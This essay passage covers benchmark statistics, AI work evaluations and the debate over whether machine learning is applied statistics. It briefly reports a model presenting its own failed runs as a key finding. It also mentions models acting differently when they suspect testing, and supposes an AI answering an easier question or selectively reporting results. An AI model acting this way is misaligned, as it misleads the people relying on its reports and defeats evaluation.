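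Miller's recommendations therefore hold for large benchmarks and middling scores, but leading models often score close to 100% on older benchmarks and close to zero on the hardest new ones. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with grouped questions and found that Miller's clustered intervals, which correct for the grouping, also contained the true value too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian model of the groups instead. That model assumes a particular distribution of difficulty across groups, so better error bars on small benchmarks may require a data model.

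### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark called a test of reasoning might mostly measure memory. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Standard errors provide no information about this, and adding more questions of the same kind would make the score more precise without making it a better measure of reasoning.

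Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). Many were meant to measure abilities, such as reasoning, that lack an agreed definition, and only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. More questions would narrow the error bars, but researchers can't judge whether the questions measure an ability until they have defined it.

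Tests of economically useful work illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval contains tasks that hundreds of experts helped build, drawn from a wide range of real jobs. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Slow adoption could explain some of that gap, so the gap is weak evidence against the benchmark. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a more direct reason for caution. It reviews GDPval and two similar benchmarks and finds their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job is working out what the task is. Brand and Burnham still expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness.

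Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to narrow the gap by testing models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing a chart and planning a research project, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Every output would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

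A score of 65% also does not mean that the models did 65% of the work. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and a single mistake can spoil an experiment that meets most of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

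Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

Comparisons between models on a test of this kind can have a large sampling error. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If one model led another by an average of 10 points over 11 tasks, a paired 95% interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks was less than about 15 points. One model could easily be 40 points ahead on charts and 10 points behind on data analysis, so the averages alone would not be enough to tell whether such a lead was real. The tasks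 are also not a random sample of office work, since they all come from one research organisation.

The index draws on many more questions, but a single number can hide differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the two October models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall score depends on how much each field counts towards it, and two models with the same total can be good at different things. Test results are an even weaker guide to how models behave in use when the models suspect they are being tested, because they may behave differently when they don't.

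Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also tested models on professional work, but with far more tasks than Epoch AI: 206, from 11 fields including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. Adding tasks to either test would narrow its error bars, but the two could still rank models differently because they sample different work. A law firm choosing between two models would probably learn more from trying both on the same few dozen of its own cases.

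## Whether machine learning is applied statistics or a separate discipline

Putting an error bar on a language model's benchmark score means using survey statistics to measure something that engineers built. It is not obvious which field such work belongs to. People who call machine learning applied statistics usually argue along these lines:

1. Statistics is the study of how to learn from noisy data.
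2. Training a model on examples is estimation from noisy data.
3. The two fields have the same goals, and the same theory explains when their methods work.
4. Machine learning is therefore statistics on a large scale, with better computers.

People who call it a separate discipline start from a different idea of what a discipline is:

1. A central question and a way of working define a discipline, whatever formulas it borrows.
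2. Machine learning asks how to build systems that improve with experience, while statistics asks what one can conclude from data.
3. Much of the work of building such systems has no counterpart in statistics.
4. Machine-learning researchers also judge their results differently, by public competition on shared data.

The premises concern methods, goals, theory and working practice, and each of these would put the boundary in a different place.

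### A neural network as nonlinear regression

The case that machine learning is applied statistics is strongest on methods. Fokoué (2025) makes it without reservation in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, arguing that statistics supplies the "what and why" of learning and computer science the "how". A single unit of a neural network has the same form as a generalised linear model, a type of regression introduced by statisticians in 1972 that includes logistic regression. Fokoué describes a deep network as a stack of such models.

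A small network shows how far this goes. Suppose y is the fall in a patient's cholesterol and x is the dose of a drug:

y = b + a₁ tanh(w₁x + c₁) + a₂ tanh(w₂x + c₂) + noise

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A machine-learning researcher would call this a network with two hidden units, and a statistician would call it a nonlinear regression with seven parameters. If the noise is normal with constant variance, minimising the squared error gives the maximum-likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, so both researchers would fit the same curve.

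The difference between the two descriptions matters when an analyst tries to interpret a parameter. Exchanging the two units leaves the curve unchanged. So does reversing the signs of a₁, w₁ and c₁ together, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Every fitted curve therefore has eight equivalent sets of parameters. With ten hidden units, the number is 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion. A standard error for a₁ means little unless the analyst first fixes an order and a sign for the units, and even then a₁ does not measure the effect of anything a doctor would recognise.

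A statistician can still put a confidence band around the curve itself, for instance by refitting the network to bootstrap samples. A neural network is thus a regression, but it does not produce the interpretable coefficients that most people run a regression to get.

### A language model fitted by maximum likelihood

A language model looks less like a regression, but its main stage of training is also maximum likelihood. Suppose the phrase "the patient" occurs ten times in a small training text, followed by "survived" seven times, "died" twice and "left" once. If the model gives these words the probabilities p, q and r, the likelihood of the ten continuations is

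p⁷ × q² × r

The likelihood is largest when the probabilities match the observed shares, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In practice, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(probability of the actual next token). This equals the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens. The loss is 0.80 with the matching probabilities and 1.10 if the three words are treated as equally likely.

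Counting works only for short contexts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token contexts, and most never occur in any text. A language model therefore computes the probabilities with a neural network, which lets it apply what it learned from one context to similar ones. The last step is a logistic regression with one outcome for each token in the vocabulary, and the earlier layers supply its inputs.

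Developers then usually train the model further on people's preferences. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, points out that a common way of doing this relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. People compare pairs of answers, and each answer gets a reward r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

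If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer estimates the rewards by maximum likelihood, so this step is ordinary statistics too.

In the next step, the developer adjusts the language model to give answers with high rewards, and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal probability of each answer is proportional to

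original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the original model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. With β = 1, the adjusted model gives A about 40% of the time, and with β = 0.5 about 65%. The developer picked β because the resulting product was useful, and neither figure estimates how often people write A or how many prefer it. "Applied statistics" accurately describes the earlier steps, but by this point the developer is designing a system's behaviour rather than estimating anything.

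Su takes a more limited position than Fokoué and gives two reasons to think language models would benefit from statistics in the narrower sense of inference and uncertainty. One is that the models depend on data throughout and produce their output at random, which calls for statistical tools. In watermarking, for example, a developer uses a secret key to select half the vocabulary at each step and makes the model favour tokens from that half. About half the tokens in ordinary text will come from the favoured halves, and the probability that at least 130 of 200 would do so by chance is less than one in 50,000. Anyone with the key can therefore run a standard hypothesis test for machine-written text.

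Statistics can also make a model faster. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it. Suppose the small model gives "survived" a probability of 0.6 and "died" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The large model always accepts a draft of "survived", accepts "died" half the time, and otherwise replaces it with "survived". The final probability of "survived" is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as with the large model alone. This is a version of rejection sampling, a technique statisticians have used for decades.

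Su's other reason is that language models are black boxes and will probably remain so. They are enormous, many different designs work about equally well, and new models replace old ones before theorists can explain them. Researchers therefore have to study the inputs and outputs and fit models to what they see, as neuroscientists do. The comparison is a good one, but it limits the conclusion, because neuroscience relies heavily on statistics without being a branch of it. Su's argument gives people who study language models a reason to work with statisticians, but it doesn't settle whether building a language model counts as statistics.

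### Mitchell's question

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the best-known case that machine learning is a separate discipline in *The Discipline of Machine Learning* (2006), a report from Carnegie Mellon University. By Mitchell's definition, a machine learns if its performance at some task reliably improves with experience. A chess program that wins more games after playing against itself meets this definition, but so does a logistic regression that predicts hepatitis deaths more accurately when it has more patient records. The definition therefore covers a good deal of statistics and doesn't separate the two fields.

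Mitchell distinguished the two fields by their central questions. In his account, statisticians ask what they can infer from data, given some modelling assumptions, and how reliably. Machine learning researchers ask how to build computer systems that improve automatically with experience, and what laws govern all learning, including learning by people and animals. Their work therefore involves questions that statisticians seldom asked, such as how to store and retrieve the data, how to combine many learning tasks in one system, and whether the computation is feasible.

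He and colleagues come close to both positions within a few lines of a report written in 2019, after a workshop of about 48 researchers, and posted online in 2025. They write that data science, machine learning and statistics have "essentially the same goals" in the problems they try to solve, then add that statistics does not share the goal of imitating humans to build autonomous learning systems. These statements are compatible if "goals" means only the problems of prediction, estimation and attribution, which occur in both fields, but they conflict if it also includes what people are trying to make.

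Both documents were also written to claim ground for their authors' own disciplines. Mitchell headed a new machine-learning department, while He and colleagues warned that statistics must lead data science or "decline and become irrelevant". Their arguments may still be sound, but neither side was neutral about where the boundary lies.

Engineering is the most visible part of what Mitchell added, but alone it is weak evidence that machine learning is a separate discipline. Training a model with 70 billion parameters by a standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights and the quantities used to update them. The total is about 1.1 terabytes, or fourteen times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. Engineers have to divide the model among many chips and keep them working together, and the likelihood function is no use for this. But a national census also needs a huge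 amount of organisation that appears in no statistical formula, and people still regard it as statistics.

Reinforcement learning provides better evidence. The system chooses actions, receives rewards and learns from the results, so its decisions determine what data it sees. The data are not i.i.d., because the system's actions change as it learns. Testing a game-playing program on held-out records of old games measures how well it predicts earlier players' moves, not how often it would win with its own.

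Fokoué counts this as statistics too, describing a learning agent as running a series of hypothesis tests to find profitable actions. Some of the history supports him. In the simplest version of the problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between a few options with unknown payoffs. William Thompson studied this version in 1933 in work on medical trials, and the statistician Herbert Robbins developed it in 1952.

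The description still leaves out the agent's purpose. Suppose a news site can show one of two headlines, and 10% of readers click on one and 10.1% on the other. A conventional test would need about 1.4 million readers for each headline to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agent doesn't need to detect it, because settling on the worse headline loses one click per thousand readers. Its purpose is to collect clicks, and it can do that well without determining which hypothesis is true.

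### Theory before and after practice

Both fields use the same mathematics and contributed to the generalization bounds described earlier, so theory does not separate them. Some people see a difference in timing, in that statisticians prove a method works before using it, while engineers use it first and prove it works later. Xihong Lin, a biostatistician at Harvard, questioned this distinction at a town hall for statisticians in 2024. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains the full record of the discussion.

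Lin recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, her first thought as a statistician was that it must be overfitting, since it had far more parameters than data. (OpenAI trained GPT-3, an earlier model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so that model had more tokens of data than parameters.) She then compared the engineers' attitude to the history of the Cox model, one of Breiman's standard data models. Cox proposed his method of fitting it on intuition, and the formal theory followed about ten years later, so statisticians too have used a method before justifying it.

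One of the scaling laws that developers use to plan language models shows how closely the two kinds of work now depend on each other. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the other quantities from a few hundred smaller training runs. The equation is a data model in Breiman's sense, and developers have used equations like it to decide how to spend millions of dollars on algorithmic models.

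It also had a statistical error. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the estimates and found that the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Such intervals would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500. Noticing this took the habit of checking whether an interval is believable, but no new theory of deep learning.

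Because the leading models keep changing, Su expects statistical research on them to form a "mosaic" of specialised topics, such as watermarking, evaluation and the choice of training data, rather than a single theory that unites the field. Simon and colleagues, however, hope for a general theory of deep learning like those in physics. If they succeed, physicists may have contributed as much to the theory as statisticians or computer scientists.

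### The common task method

The fields have differed most clearly in how researchers work. Much machine-learning research is organised as competitions on shared data, an approach the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method. Competitors build prediction rules from published training data, and a referee scores each rule on hidden test data.

According to Liberman, the method grew out of a scandal over research funding. In the 1960s John Pierce, a Bell Labs engineer and colleague of Tukey's, reviewed American research on machine translation. He thought the field was full of "glamour and deceit", and that it had impressive linguistic theories but produced poor translations. His criticism nearly ended American funding for the field.

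Funding returned in the 1980s because researchers found a way to answer this criticism. A group at IBM had obtained the records of the Canadian parliament in English and French, a large collection of matched translations. The US defence research agency DARPA began funding work on speech and language on the condition that teams compete on shared data. A government standards institute kept the test data and scored the systems, so sponsors could see whether a system had improved without having to accept the theory behind it.

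Liberman found that error rates in such competitions tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor. If the error rate starts at 40% and falls by a tenth each year, it will be about 14% after ten years. Most of the progress comes from small improvements, and even a gain of one percentage point may be worth celebrating.

The Stanford statistician David Donoho brought the common task method to his colleagues' attention. According to Porcu, El Moukari and colleagues (2025) in *Data Science*, he held in 2017 that the method was the "secret sauce" of the prediction culture and that orthodox statisticians had mostly ignored it. He thought Breiman had described the culture correctly but missed the reason for its success. He argued that the fields in which machine learning had done well were essentially those that had used the method systematically.

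This is suggestive, but the fields were not a random sample. Organisers can only run a competition when answers are easy to score, as with speech or handwriting, and prediction may also work best on such problems. The Fragile Families Challenge applied the same method to a noisier problem, and its best entries barely improved on a simple regression.

*Thoughts on David Donoho's "Fifty Years of Data Science"* (2017), a reply on the blog Simply Statistics, argues that statisticians overlooked developments like this one because their habit of using mathematics as their main tool kept them from recognizing good work that relied on software engineering, such as work on cleaning and transforming data.

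### Shared data, code and competition

Donoho later decided that competition was only part of the explanation. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that progress becomes very fast when researchers share their data, share code that anyone can run immediately, and compete on a public score. He calls the result frictionless reproducibility. A researcher can repeat someone else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and see whether the score improves. Each missing ingredient causes a different problem:

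| What researchers share | What is missing | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | A competition | Exploratory data analysis | No agreed task to improve on |
| Data and a competition | Code | The Netflix Prize | Nobody can build directly on others' methods |
| Code and a competition | Data | Research on private patient records | No common dataset |

Donoho warns that researchers may learn nothing from a competition without shared code. When the entries are close, the winner may be a collection of random adjustments that happened to score well in that contest. He relies on the research community to examine the code and decide which ideas are worth keeping.

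According to *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), the journal version of the article appeared with 16 discussions, one of which described the path to frictionless reproducibility in its title as "Still Under Construction".

Language models are a difficult case for Donoho's explanation. As Su notes, even developers who release a model's weights almost never disclose what they trained it on. The models have still improved quickly, so the full combination of shared data, shared code and competition cannot be necessary for fast progress. Donoho mentions that worldwide computing capacity had grown perhaps ten-thousandfold since the smartphone era began. Computing power and investment may account for much of the progress he attributes to sharing.

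### Whether competition narrows a field

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson make a more fundamental criticism in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). They interviewed researchers and analysed publications to explain why artificial-intelligence research had concentrated on ever larger neural networks. Their explanation begins with the same change in funding that Liberman describes:

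1. From the late 1980s, American government sponsors wanted measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.
2. Benchmarks met this demand by reducing progress to predictive accuracy on shared datasets.
3. A clear score made it easy for newcomers to join and for everyone to see who was ahead, so the field grew quickly.
4. Making existing methods larger was a dependable way to raise the score, while an unfamiliar idea would usually lose at first.
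5. Researchers therefore had little reason to explore alternatives, or to work on qualities the score left out, such as whether people could understand a model or how much energy it used.

An example in Donoho's article supports them, although he uses it for another purpose. The neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and attention and money then went to neural networks. Donoho argues that researchers now know of other designs that could have matched its score, and that these are easier to explain and need much less computation. He concludes that the competition mattered more than deep learning, which was replaceable. But if such designs could have done as well, the example also shows how one early victory can decide what a field works on for the next ten years.

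Competition can also break up an orthodoxy. Neural networks were unfashionable before 2012, but sceptics had to take them seriously once they scored well in a public competition. Pierce would have welcomed that. But the winning approach then has most of the money and researchers, so its rivals can no longer compete on equal terms.

Porcu and colleagues worry about a related split within data science. They think that if computational discoveries come ever faster, the people who study foundations may be unable to keep up, and the two groups could separate altogether. They suggest measuring how useful a discovery is, so that fast progress does not just produce redundant results.

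Everyday tools show a milder version of the same division. *Reflections on the Future of Statistics Education in a Technological Era* (Alexander, Gaskell and Davies, 2026) reports that statisticians write many of the packages for the programming language R, often to accompany a new theoretical result. Machine-learning researchers and engineers write more of the libraries for Python, the main language for neural networks. But Alexander and colleagues, who teach statistics at Glasgow, recommend teaching both languages. The fields differ more clearly in working practice than in methods or theory, but people can learn new practices.

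### What statisticians said in 2024

The 2024 town hall showed that statisticians disagree about which practices to keep. The most radical speaker was Eric Xing, a computer scientist who heads an artificial intelligence university in Abu Dhabi. Xing argued that statisticians find satisfaction in abstractions such as optimality, causality and uncertainty quantification. He said this can create an illusion of understanding and make researchers stop too early. He wanted them to work on whole problems, including data engineering and the final product.

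Xing also questioned whether knowledge has to take the form of equations. He said that a winemaker who reliably makes good wine knows something, even without knowing any chemistry. He also asked whether anyone needs the equations of fluid dynamics if he can "pour a glass of water safely 100 times."

A statistician would reply that one can calculate how much evidence 100 successes provide. If the true failure rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts. A 3% failure rate is good enough for pouring water, but a system that handles a million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day at that rate. The calculation also assumes that later attempts resemble the first hundred, with a similar glass, jug and person pouring.

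Abel Rodriguez defended this kind of reasoning as one of the profession's main strengths. He described the "reproducibility crisis", the failure of many published findings to hold up when others repeat the studies, as a crisis in managing uncertainty. But he agreed with part of Xing's complaint. He said many statisticians lack basic software skills and are better at studying one dataset in depth than at thinking about systems that run repeatedly with no expert watching.

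The disagreement was sharpest over data. Xing asked why statisticians worry so much about distributions and distribution shift, when it might now be possible to collect and store nearly everything and treat the data themselves as the knowledge. Lin had already given an example of why they worry. She said that 86% of the large studies linking genes to disease had used European populations. The resulting risk scores are about half as accurate in Asian populations as in European ones, and about a quarter as accurate in African populations. Collecting data from another million Europeans would not fix this. Xing did add the condition that data collection be comprehensive enough, but much of a statistician's work is finding out whether it has been.

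Since doctoral students will not get more time for training, Dan Nettleton suggested a compromise in which the core that every statistician must know shrinks so that the profession as a whole can know more. He compared statisticians to the trees in Breiman's random forest, which predict well together because they differ. He called the comparison imperfect, and one limit is that averaging varied trees helps only if each tree is better than guessing. The shared core therefore has to be large enough to make every statistician competent.

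Bhramar Mukherjee had more modest expectations for the profession. She advised statisticians to accept that they are unlikely to build better language models themselves, and to contribute careful evaluation, sampling and attention to bias. Donoho called practically every point Xing made "solid gold" and said statisticians were in denial about them. He also doubted that renaming departments "statistics and data science" would achieve much, because he thought the two could not simply be joined together.

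### Statistical warrant

Sosa and Betancourt approach the question by asking what has to be true before anyone can rely on a result. They distinguish an output, such as a number or a prediction, from the procedure that produced it and from its warrant, the reasons why the output supports a particular claim or action. A full statistical warrant specifies ten things:

- the question, and the quantity that would answer it
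- the possible states of the world under consideration
- how someone collected the data
- the assumptions that link the data to the answer
- the procedure
- the assessment of uncertainty
- the method of validation
- the cost of different errors
- who is accountable for the result

More computing power can reduce errors in carrying out a procedure, but Sosa and Betancourt argue that it cannot by itself determine which question to ask, justify an assumption that cannot be tested with the data, or establish who is responsible if something goes wrong.

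They are particularly concerned about what they call target substitution, in which an analyst or an AI system answers an easier question than the one asked. For example, someone asks whether a treatment reduces deaths and receives a list of the variables that best predict death. The list may be correct and well written, but it does not answer the question.

Selective reporting is another danger when analyses are quick and easy to run. If an AI system runs 100 independent tests on pure noise at the 5% level and reports the best result, the chance of at least one "significant" finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A reader who sees only that finding cannot know about the other 99 tests. Sosa and Betancourt therefore want a short record to accompany important analyses, including the steps of the analysis, the conditions for suspending the system, and the names of the people and institutions responsible.

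Sosa and Betancourt's proposal does not depend on who does the work. They accept that people without the title of statistician may do it well, that statisticians may do it badly, and that AI systems may contribute to every part. A black-box model can have a warrant that a logistic regression lacks. This avoids Breiman's division, but it stretches the word "statistical" to cover tasks such as deciding who is accountable for a hospital's mistakes, which is usually a job for managers and lawyers. Sosa and Betancourt also give no evidence that organisations which keep such records make better decisions.

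### Who checks a system, and what they miss

The answer to the disciplinary question matters most when an organisation has to decide whether to trust a system. Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads a pneumonia patient's records and recommends either admission or treatment at home. The two views lead to different inspections:

| | Machine learning as applied statistics | Machine learning as a separate discipline |
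|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A statistician, independent of the developer | Engineers, with a referee who holds the test data |
| Main standard | Whether the data and assumptions support the claim, and with what uncertainty | The score on hidden cases compared with rival systems, and reliable operation |
| Likely to find | Unrepresentative patients, confounding, intervals that are too narrow | Software faults, slow or unstable performance, a better available system |
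| Likely to miss | Faults between the data and the model, changes after the study | A high score that answers the wrong question |

A statistician might validate the software on 2,000 patients and report its error rate with a confidence interval. But if the program cuts off long records, and the oxygen readings come at the end, it may misjudge the sickest patients, and there could be too few of them to change the overall error rate noticeably. An engineer who followed one long record through the program would find the fault quickly. The study would also go out of date if the supplier replaced the model a month later. Su points out that companies often update language models without announcing it, and regards detecting such changes as a statistical problem too.

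The engineers' inspection can fail even when the software works perfectly. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project to identify which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to treat at home. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, so it would have won a competition based on predictive performance. But another model trained on the same data produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

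The pattern was real because the hospital had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. Test patients from the same records had received the same care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate. But using the rule to send such patients home could have killed them. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found.
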